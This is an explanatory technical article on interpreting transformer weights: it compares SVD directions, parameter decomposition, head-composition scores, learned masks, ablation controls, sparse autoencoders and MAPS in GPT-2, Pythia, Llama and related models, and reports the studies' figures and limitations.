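VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and kept 9,972 in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. Training with half, twice or four times as many available subcomponents hardly changed how many remained in use.

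Each of these matrices has a rank of up to 768, so an SVD could have returned up to 18,432 components in total. VPD used far fewer subcomponents overall, and the query matrix in the second layer needed only 15. Some individual matrices may still have more subcomponents than their rank. But the results suggest that, at least in this small model, VPD's main advantage over an SVD is that it can choose directions that aren't perpendicular and that match how the network uses its weights.

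Many subcomponents had a recognisable role. One in the second layer's query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one in the key matrix responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Most subcomponents in the query and key matrices had substantial weights in several heads. One pair directs attention to the previous few tokens in several heads. An SVD of each head would divide this mechanism into separate pieces.

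The decomposition only partly meets its own standard. Keeping just the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 20%. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

The search for harmful multipliers did more damage. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would hardly ever matter, but they consider the present level of robustness too low. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether parameter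 decomposition separates intended connections from interference in a model where both are known.

Unlike an SVD, all these methods need data. In VPD, the importances come from a second transformer that reads the activations from every layer of the model. The subcomponents and a small leftover matrix add up to the original weights whatever the text, but the text determines how the weights are divided. If none of the text requires a certain ability, the weights behind it look unimportant everywhere, and nothing in VPD's training favors giving them their own subcomponent.

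## Do singular directions cause the behaviour they seem to describe?

Head 7 in the last layer of GPT-2 small has a write direction that promotes "herself", "her" and "She". Its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other pronoun direction that Ahmad and colleagues list in *Beyond Components*. From the weights alone, this direction looks like the model's main way of choosing "she" over "he".

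This direction contributes almost nothing to that choice. In sentences about men, such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", the head's input had an average dot product of 0.755 with the read direction. In sentences about women the average was 0.774, so the head promotes "her" about equally for both. A direction in head 9 of layer 10 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average dot product goes from −0.273 for men to 0.652 for women. Scaled by its singular value, the first direction's output changes by about 0.4 between the two contexts, and the second's changes by about 8.5.

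A token list shows what a direction would promote if something activated it. To find out whether the model relies on it, one has to intervene, and the simplest way is to delete one term from the matrix:

M' = M − σ_i u_i v_i^T.

Setting σ_i to zero removes σ_i (v_i · x) u_i from the matrix's output for an input x and leaves its other terms unchanged. The rest of the model then runs as usual, so any change in the prediction includes the response of later layers. Although the direction comes from the weights, this test requires running the model on text.

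### Deleting single directions

The 2022 study of GPT-2 tested this on head 3 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, the head with directions for fire and ice. The prompt strongly suggested the word "fire", and the head's directions were deleted one at a time. Deleting the fire direction lowered the log probability of "fire" much more than deleting the others did, while deleting the ice direction raised it.

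The first result is close to what would be expected from the token list, because only one layer follows this head, but it does show that the prompt activated the direction. The ice result has two possible explanations. The direction may lower the logit of "fire" while raising that of "ice", or deleting the direction may take probability away from "ice", which softmax then distributes among other words. Reporting logits instead of log probabilities would have distinguished between these explanations.

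Deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The researchers attributed this to processing being spread over many components. A reader suggested deleting every direction without a theme and, separately, every direction with one, but the study didn't run this test. Larger edits can work, as when Gentile and colleagues removed many background directions from CLIP at once.

### Channels between heads

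Merullo and colleagues looked for directions that connect one head to another, starting from GPT-2 small's known circuit for indirect object identification. In the prompt "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a duplicate-token head (layer 3, head 0) detects that "John" occurs twice. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to write a signal that makes a mover head (layer 9, head 9) attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

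To find the signal in the weights, they used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues. For the OV matrix M of an inhibition head and the QK matrix Q of the mover head, it is

C = ‖M^T Q‖_F / (‖M‖_F ‖Q‖_F).

With whole matrices the score was too noisy to be useful, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore replaced M with a single term of its SVD. The singular value then cancels, leaving

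C_i = ‖Q^T u_i‖ / ‖Q‖_F,

which measures how strongly the mover head's query side responds to the write direction u_i.

The whole-matrix score C hides such connections because C² is the mean of the C_i², weighted by σ_i². If a head has 64 equal singular values, and 63 terms score 0.1 while one scores 0.5, the score for the whole head is only 0.117.

In head 6 of layer 8, one term scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's 64 terms. The highest of 64 normally distributed random numbers is usually two or three standard deviations above average. The other inhibition heads also had one or two dominant terms, and two of the duplicate-token head's terms stood out in its connection to the inhibition heads. But Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier in the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because an induction head needs to know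 which token came before, and identifying a token takes many directions.

#### Testing the channels

The inhibition score is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, though deleting it from head 3 in layer 7 had little effect.

Another test kept only one term in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the test kept the terms picked out by the composition score, and to 0.04 when it kept the terms with the largest singular values. A term's connection to a later head was therefore a much better guide to its importance for inhibition than its singular value was.

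Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one write direction. For one direction of head 10 in layer 8, multiples with one sign made the mover head attend less to whichever name came first, and multiples with the other sign made it attend less to the second name. The replacement vector came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the sentence, so the direction must encode a name's position rather than the name itself. A list of tokens would probably not have revealed this. Random heads and terms outside the channel did not have the same effect.

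Replacing the activation along a direction can change the prediction even when the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Makelov and colleagues call this the subspace illusion. It can happen when the direction combines a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with a part that would affect the output but normally stays constant.

In reply, Merullo and colleagues swapped the signal in the inhibition channel between nearly identical sentences. On average this removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead over the other name, and it switched the prediction in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from Makelov and colleagues, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. Large effects can't rule out the illusion, since an illusory direction can also produce them. The deletion tests are better evidence because they only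 remove what the heads were already writing.

#### Finding the missing item

The inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, especially in lists, where repeating an item would be a mistake. Merullo and colleagues based a task on this. Each prompt lists several things to buy, then names all but one of them in a new order, and the model must supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

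GPT-2 small chose the right item from a list of three 64% of the time and did worse on longer lists, partly because it tends to name the last item. Scaling one direction could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last item, so the researchers combined three directions from two inhibition heads. They tried 21 values for each direction, in all 9,261 combinations. This three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. With around nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up.

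Setting the three directions to the region for the correct item raised accuracy with three items from 64% to 86%. With eight items, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The intervention doesn't give the model a new ability, because it requires knowing where the correct item is. The results show that the mover head can often retrieve the right item when it receives the right signal, and that the unmodified model often fails to produce that signal.

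Merullo and colleagues link the crowded space to the model's failures on long lists, but their evidence is mainly that the two occur together. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also did worse on longer lists, though their performance declined more slowly, and nobody checked whether the same mechanism was responsible. In Pythia-160M, they found an inhibition head with a single dominant term. Adding this term to earlier versions of the model strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

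They also used the composition score to look for unknown connections. The strongest connection to the mover head came from a term of head 3 in layer 8. This head attends to nouns that suit the current verb. It puts about 35% of its attention on "pork" after "eating", but about 5% after "drinking". Deleting the term changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and adding a large multiple of its write direction raised the mover head's attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and not consistently. A high composition score shows that one head can influence another, but finding out what the influence is for takes further experiments.

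### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues tested all the singular directions of GPT-2 small together. They gave each term a mask value m_i between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T (m_i x + (1 − m_i) x'),

where x' comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. If m_i is 1, the term works normally. If it is 0, the term receives the input from the other prompt. In QK matrices, m_i simply scales the term, so a value of 0 deletes it.

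Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_m) + λ Σ_i m_i.

The first part of the loss is the KL divergence between the original predictions p and the masked model's predictions p_m. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes the masks towards zero. Ahmad and colleagues trained separate masks for three tasks: finding the missing name, choosing between "he" and "she", and completing a year so that it is later than another. They counted a direction as kept if its mask value was above 0.01.

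| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing name | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions, counting those that include biases, so these percentages mean the masks kept roughly 3,200 directions for the missing name, 1,800 for the year and 1,200 for the pronoun. A whole head has 129 directions, so 3,200 is equivalent to about 25 complete heads. The low agreement on years doesn't necessarily mean the masked model was wrong, because many different years are correct, but without an accuracy figure we can't tell how often it was.

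A direction may also affect predictions even if its mask value is near zero. The "herself" direction got a value of 0.000013 because its input is nearly the same for men and women, so swapping one for the other changes little. But deleting it would remove an output of about 17 along a direction that promotes feminine pronouns, which might well shift predictions towards "he".

#### Several jobs in one head

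The masks kept several directions in the name-mover heads, and Ahmad and colleagues examined what each one adds to the attention scores. In the QK matrix of head 6 in layer 9, one direction gives a very high score to the first token of the text. The seventh gives names an average score of +3.52 and verbs such as "went" an average of −4.44. The 28th gives higher scores to names, especially when they first appear. In one sentence, it gave "Kevin" 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at the second.

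In head 9 of the same layer, another direction scored the second mention of a name an average of 2.31 lower than the first. This name-mover head seems to perform part of the function that earlier researchers attributed to the inhibition heads.

Other roles are less convincing. One direction in head 0 of layer 10 supposedly favours the correct name, but it scored that name higher than the alternative in only 54–59% of cases, when chance would give 50%. In the year task, one direction in head 1 of layer 9 scored the relevant year highest in 90.9% of prompts, but other directions in the head did so more reliably. Its mask value was only 0.00003, so a direction can closely match the task and still be dispensable.

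#### Changing "he" to "she"

To test causation directly, Ahmad and colleagues selected OV directions related to pronouns. For each, they replaced the dot product v_i · x with its average ā_i for the other gender. They added the resulting change, multiplied by a factor s, to the final residual stream:

s σ_i (ā_i − v_i · x) u_i.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that switched to the other pronoun.

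| Directions changed | Original pronoun | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pronoun directions | he | 83.5 | 100 | 100 |
| All pronoun directions | she | 4.7 | 67.0 | 100 |
| Masculine only | he | 8.9 | 43.0 | 100 |
| Feminine only | she | 2.8 | 12.3 | 99.1 |

Only the s = 1 column uses changes of a natural size. At that size, the directions account for most choices of "he" but few of "she". In sentences about women, the swap reduced the average lead of "she" from 2.84 to 1.01 but did not reverse it, so other parts of the model must also support "she".

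The perfect results at larger values of s were almost guaranteed. The researchers added the vector at the very end of the model, where its effect on the logits nearly matches its token list. Adding enough of any vector that promotes "she" over "he" will eventually change the answer, whether or not the model normally uses that vector.

### Controls for a causal claim

A causal claim needs comparisons with other edits. Ahmad and colleagues state that their learned selection reproduced the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values, but give no figures. Even a clear advantage would show only that training a mask is better than choosing directions without training. The masks have about 37,000 adjustable values, fitted to one or two thousand prompts per task, so the selection depends on data even though the directions come from the weights.

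The missing control is a mask trained on other rank-one terms that add up to the same matrix, such as terms with rotated write directions. If masks on these terms were equally sparse and accurate, the singular vectors would not be special. The rotation control that Franco and colleagues used in Pythia doesn't settle this, because it changed the matrix. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that singular directions are not guaranteed to match the model's actual subroutines, and that their masks can select fixed directions but not rotate them.

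Random directions are a useful baseline for experiments that try to steer a model towards a chosen answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) includes a test with four answer options, each the target once per prompt, so an edit that ignores the target succeeds exactly 25% of the time. Random directions perpendicular to the learned ones succeeded 24.5–25.1% of the time, so changing attention along an arbitrary direction was not enough to steer the model to the target.

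Some controls check that the edit removes what it is meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined code that was supposed to switch off one head of GPT-2 small. The code set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the output matrix had already mixed all the heads together. The measured effects had almost no correlation with those of a correct version (0.057), and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Deleting a term from one head's OV matrix avoids this mistake.

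Huang then chose the five heads whose removal most hurt a copying task and tested them on new examples. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. But removing these heads also hurt arithmetic, so the damage may not be specific to copying. Their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a bigger test (p = 0.274).

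The 2022 study compared different deletions on one prompt, and Merullo and colleagues compared their channels with other heads and terms. Ahmad and colleagues tested the pronoun directions only on pronoun sentences, so we don't know what else those edits would change.

### Components that compensate

Deleting a direction can also make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the stated fact.

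The researchers chose neurons and singular directions whose token lists contained words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", then tested their effect on the answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. Many other candidates had no effect or worked against the correct answer. In Gemma-2-9B, a neuron that promotes "wrong" reduced the correct answer's lead for true statements and also for false ones, where one might expect it to help.

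To see how components respond to each other, the researchers varied the main neurons' activations gradually. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement and a' its activation on the partner. Setting the activation to v corresponds to a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a') / (a − a').

At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has its value from the partner statement. If a is 6 and a' is 2, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2. This pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement, rather than only removing the information that the statement is true. Deleting a singular term has the same problem, because it sets v_i · x to zero whether or not zero is a normal value for it.

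Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution of another component r followed roughly a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

If γ_r is negative, the component opposes the main neuron's signal, and opposes it less when the signal shrinks. Of 81 candidates in later positions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component that seems to switch on as a backup after a deletion may therefore have been active already, and now have less signal to oppose. Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's missing-name circuit followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

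This means the 7–14% drop from deleting one inhibition term could understate the term's normal effect. It is also a reason not to judge directions only by their direct contribution to the logits, as Subspace Contribution Analysis does. The weights still help predict the responses. Components whose read weights better matched the main neuron's write direction tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

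In larger models, the main components were all neurons, and singular directions contributed little. The strongest published singular direction in Qwen2.5-7B contributed 0.22 to a total lead of 18.76, or about 1%, and those in Llama-3-8B contributed less. But the candidates were chosen for their readable token lists, which would have missed GPT-2's inhibition directions, and the study covers only true-or-false questions in a fixed template.

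## How do readings from weights compare with readings from activations?

Researchers ran GPT-2 small to learn how it finds the missing name in a sentence, and identified several heads that copy names and others that suppress them. Elhelo and Geva later found all of these heads from the weights alone, plus 25 previously unreported heads with similar functions.

The two results don't conflict. A head whose weights would copy a name has no visible effect if it attends to something else in the test sentences, but it may matter in a different task. The weights determine everything a model can do with an input, including responses that no test text triggers. Activations show which of these responses occur, how often, and in what combinations.

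### Patterns in the data that the model ignores

The usual argument for analysing weights is that it takes little compute and doesn't tie the findings to a dataset. Chughtai and Bushnaq give another reason in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that a method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations that may not be features of the model, because activations preserve patterns from the data whether or not later layers use them.

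Suppose a model takes two numbers as input, and in its data the pairs always lie on a complicated curve. If the model processes the two numbers independently, the curve plays no part in its computation. But the curve still appears in the activations, and an SAE would use many directions to describe it.

An SAE can also divide information differently from the model. Suppose every input is a red or blue square or circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four directions would learn "red square", "red circle" and so on, because each input would then activate one direction instead of two. If each input instead had three properties from each of two groups, it would activate nine combined directions but only six separate ones, so an SAE would learn the separate ones. In both cases the SAE learns the sparser option, regardless of what later layers read.

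A layer's output weights show which directions in its activations affect the rest of the network, which the activations alone do not show. For example, a layer can compute x² for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with three neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and output weights of 1, 2 and 2. At x = 3 the neurons have the values 3, 2 and 1, which gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The rest of the network depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2), but the activations vary most along roughly (1, 0.74, 0.33), which is 36 degrees away. An SVD of the output weights gives the direction (1, 2, 2).

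It would do much worse in a realistic layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions and write the results to a stream of 10,000 dimensions. An SVD of the output matrix has at most 10,000 terms, so it can't have a separate term for each function either. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using information from several layers or splitting the weights directly into circuits, as parameter decomposition does. Goodfire reports that parameter decomposition also works on both attention and MLP layers, which has been difficult for activation-based methods.

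Readers of the post objected that an intervention can show whether a model uses a direction. The reply was that a direction only close to a real feature could pass the same test. Readers also argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if the model handles colour and shape separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that their examples are not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

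### What the weights leave out

Another reader pointed out that identical weights can be safe with one set of inputs and unsafe with another. Whether a classifier is safe depends on what its two classes are, and the weights don't contain that information. The "herself" direction in GPT-2 small is a milder example, because you can tell only from its inputs that it hardly affects the choice of pronoun.

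Weight readings also tend to treat parts of a model separately even when their effects depend on each other, as with a head's OV and QK matrices or the matrices of an MLP layer. Corrections such as weighting an SVD by the activations make the results depend on data, which removes an advantage of using weights alone.

### Scoring heads for known relations

Elhelo and Geva measured how well weights predict what heads do. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), uses a head's token-to-token table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, and a list of token pairs that express a relation, such as "France" and "Paris". The head's score is the share of pairs whose second token is among the k tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the first.

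For most relations k was 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and k = 10, a random ordering would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a given pair right. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing against randomly initialised heads. Reversing the signs in the table tests whether a head suppresses the second token instead.

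They scored the heads of six models for 20 relations from their weights, then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and calculated the same score from each head's output. The table shows the correlation between the two scores across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. In the middle column, each head could attend only to the word being tested, such as "England".

| Relation | Word alone | Whole prompt |
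|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| English to Spanish | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Most relations had correlations above 0.7 when the head attended only to the word. The drop for last letters suggests that some heads do something different when they can attend to the rest of the prompt. A high correlation may come largely from a few heads that stand out on both scores, so the scores for the other heads may still be inaccurate.

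The heads also mattered for the models' answers. Removing the highest-scoring heads for capitals reduced Pythia-12B's accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% but hardly changed its accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. Removing the heads for comparatives, such as "faster", had a less specific effect. It lowered accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20% and on other tasks from 92% to 63%. These tests removed up to 150 heads, so they don't show that any single head was necessary.

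MAPS can also search for functions that nobody has specified. It takes the 30 tokens whose embeddings a head amplifies most, lists the five tokens the head promotes for each one, and prompts GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. One head, for example, mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". A human check found that GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

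MAPS ignores the QK matrix and the biases, and it works less well in early layers. It also can't represent anything that doesn't fit into a pair of tokens, such as an idiom or a position in the text. It uses the whole table of token pairs rather than an SVD. Elhelo and Geva criticise the 2022 study of GPT-2 for labelling singular vectors without considering which inputs lead to which outputs, but they did not test whether pairs of read and write directions would predict a head's behaviour as well as the table does.

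### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative

Training an SAE takes much more compute than an SVD and produces many more directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training one SAE took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU and used 500 million tokens of text. For Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, each SAE had 73,728 directions. An SVD of a matrix that reads from this stream needs no text but produces at most 2,304 directions.

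An SAE can learn more directions than an SVD can return, which should help with superposition, but those directions may not match the true features. The same study created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE all reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. These are poor results, but even 7% of 3,200 is 224 features, while an SVD in the same space could return at most 100 directions.

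The SVD is more stable than SAE features, at least for a fixed model. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that SAE features depend heavily on the text the SAE is trained on, and Gentile and colleagues cite evidence that similar datasets can produce entirely different sets of features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared partly random SAEs with ordinary SAEs on real activations. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the accuracy of automatic labels, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. For changing one fact about a subject without affecting others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones scored 0.72. The label results are consistent with those of Heap and colleagues for random transformers.

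However, the best-performing of these versions could still learn a lot, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixing the directions completely reduced performance more. The share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. The study describes its results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

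It did not include singular vectors, and there seems to be no published comparison of singular vectors and SAE features on all of these tests. ROTATE's advantage over SAEs doesn't show how singular vectors would compare, because ROTATE isn't an SVD. A fair comparison would need random controls for both methods, such as partly frozen SAEs and rotated singular vectors.

### Reading connections between features

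Some methods combine weights and activations. For example, Franco and colleagues take the singular vectors of the matrix a head uses and check which ones are present in the activations for a given text. By contrast, a probe is a classifier trained on activations, and it may detect information that the model never uses.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) start from activations instead. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that writes it back to the residual stream. They compared the encoder vectors with the token embeddings and the decoder vectors with the unembedding, much as one projects read and write directions.

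In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, almost no early features promoted a coherent group of tokens, but by the last layer more than half did. Features that detected a coherent group instead became rare after the first third of the model. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, but the pattern supports the idea that many early directions have a meaning that can't be expressed in the output vocabulary.

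Liu and Deng also multiplied the decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices to predict which features affect attention. They tested the predictions by removing individual features while the model processed the text that activated each most strongly. At the median, removing a feature that seemed to direct a head's queries changed the attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature with a decoder vector of the same length. The predictions therefore hold when a feature is strongly active, but the test doesn't show how much these features matter on ordinary text.

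#### Spurious connections

Some connections between features result only from superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to apply a known set of connections to 128 features after compressing them into 16 dimensions. The network has 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible connections but only 4,096 weights, apart from biases, so it can't set each connection separately, and some appear as by-products of others. In a simpler version of the network, the intended connections were similar in two separately trained copies, while the by-products were unrelated.

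*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) reports a large but harmful weight in a one-layer language model. In W_U W_E, the table for the direct path from input to output, the largest entry for the token "IN" promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this entry can only make predictions worse. A poor set of learned features can't be the cause, because the table connects tokens directly. The tables that MAPS reads may contain similar entries.

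To find the connections that matter, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Var_p(a).

Here a is the list of the connection's contributions to the logits, and Var_p is their variance, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If a connection raises a single token's logit by 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is that token's probability. The effectiveness is 0.125 if p is 0.5 but only about 0.00005 if p is 0.0001. A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

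Large weights were sometimes useful, as in a feature for Chinese text that promoted parts of Chinese characters, but sometimes misleading. One feature responded to line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and these mostly cancelled against the attention layer's information about position. The feature depended on attention to recognise computer code and on negative weights to exclude other kinds of white space.

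Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01. But writing out every connection had expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million, so around 100 million remained after the removal. Nearly half the connections in a random sample improved predictions on average. Turner and colleagues concluded that filtering alone won't produce a readable model and that a better set of features is needed. Their filter also required about 537 million tokens of text.

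*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested other ways of ranking connections in the toy model of Olah and colleagues. With the best ranking for reducing loss, removing harmful connections brought the loss below the original network's. A different ranking was best at recovering the known connections.

### Describing one weight at a time

Individual matrix entries are usually poor units of explanation, but they may work better in weight-sparse transformers, where training forces nearly all weights to zero. Rotating the residual stream of such a model would replace the zeros with nonzero values, so its coordinates can have a meaning that GPT-2's coordinates lack.

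Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and gave those positions to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One such rule checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

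To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. The rule's score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

where recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns in the first test and inverse is the share that returns in the second. If these are 90% and 20%, the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. The table shows the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column required reliably high scores across ten further samples of text.

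| Model | Original text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, 12–31% of the sparse models' weights have a single short description, but the figure is 9.6–15.0% under the strictest test. Either way, the gap between sparse and dense models is large. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had higher rates than the dense ones.

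Weights can have more specific roles than the neurons they feed. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. Another weight helps the model predict when to close a quotation. No rule based only on the current token could describe this weight (the best scored −0.98), but a rule that could also check the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have roles that rules based only on the current token can't express.

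These descriptions show when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also depend on data, so a weight that matters only for inputs missing from the sample would look useless.

### Choosing a method for a question

Weights are the better starting point for a quick scan of a model. MAPS can score every head for a relation without running the model, and an SVD can list each head's main directions. The results work best as a shortlist, since they don't show which heads the model uses for a particular task.

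Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires activations and interventions, because many of the connections in the weights are inactive on any one prompt. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid spurious connections. These graphs trace the connections active on a single prompt. Weights can still be used to find which earlier components a head could be reading from. Measuring how often a feature occurs, or which features occur together, also requires a representative sample of text.

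Weights have the strongest advantage, in principle, for finding rare behaviour. If a behaviour is triggered once in a billion tokens on average, a random sample of 500 million tokens has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Even if the sample contains one, an SAE probably won't learn a direction for it, given how few uncommon features the SAEs recovered from artificial activations. The weights behind the behaviour are present whatever the sample contains, but an analyst would have to recognise them among thousands of directions, and superposition might spread them across several.

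None of the studies described so far tested this directly. To test it, one could train a model to have a known rare behaviour, give one team only its weights and another only its activations on ordinary text, and compare how often each team finds the behaviour.
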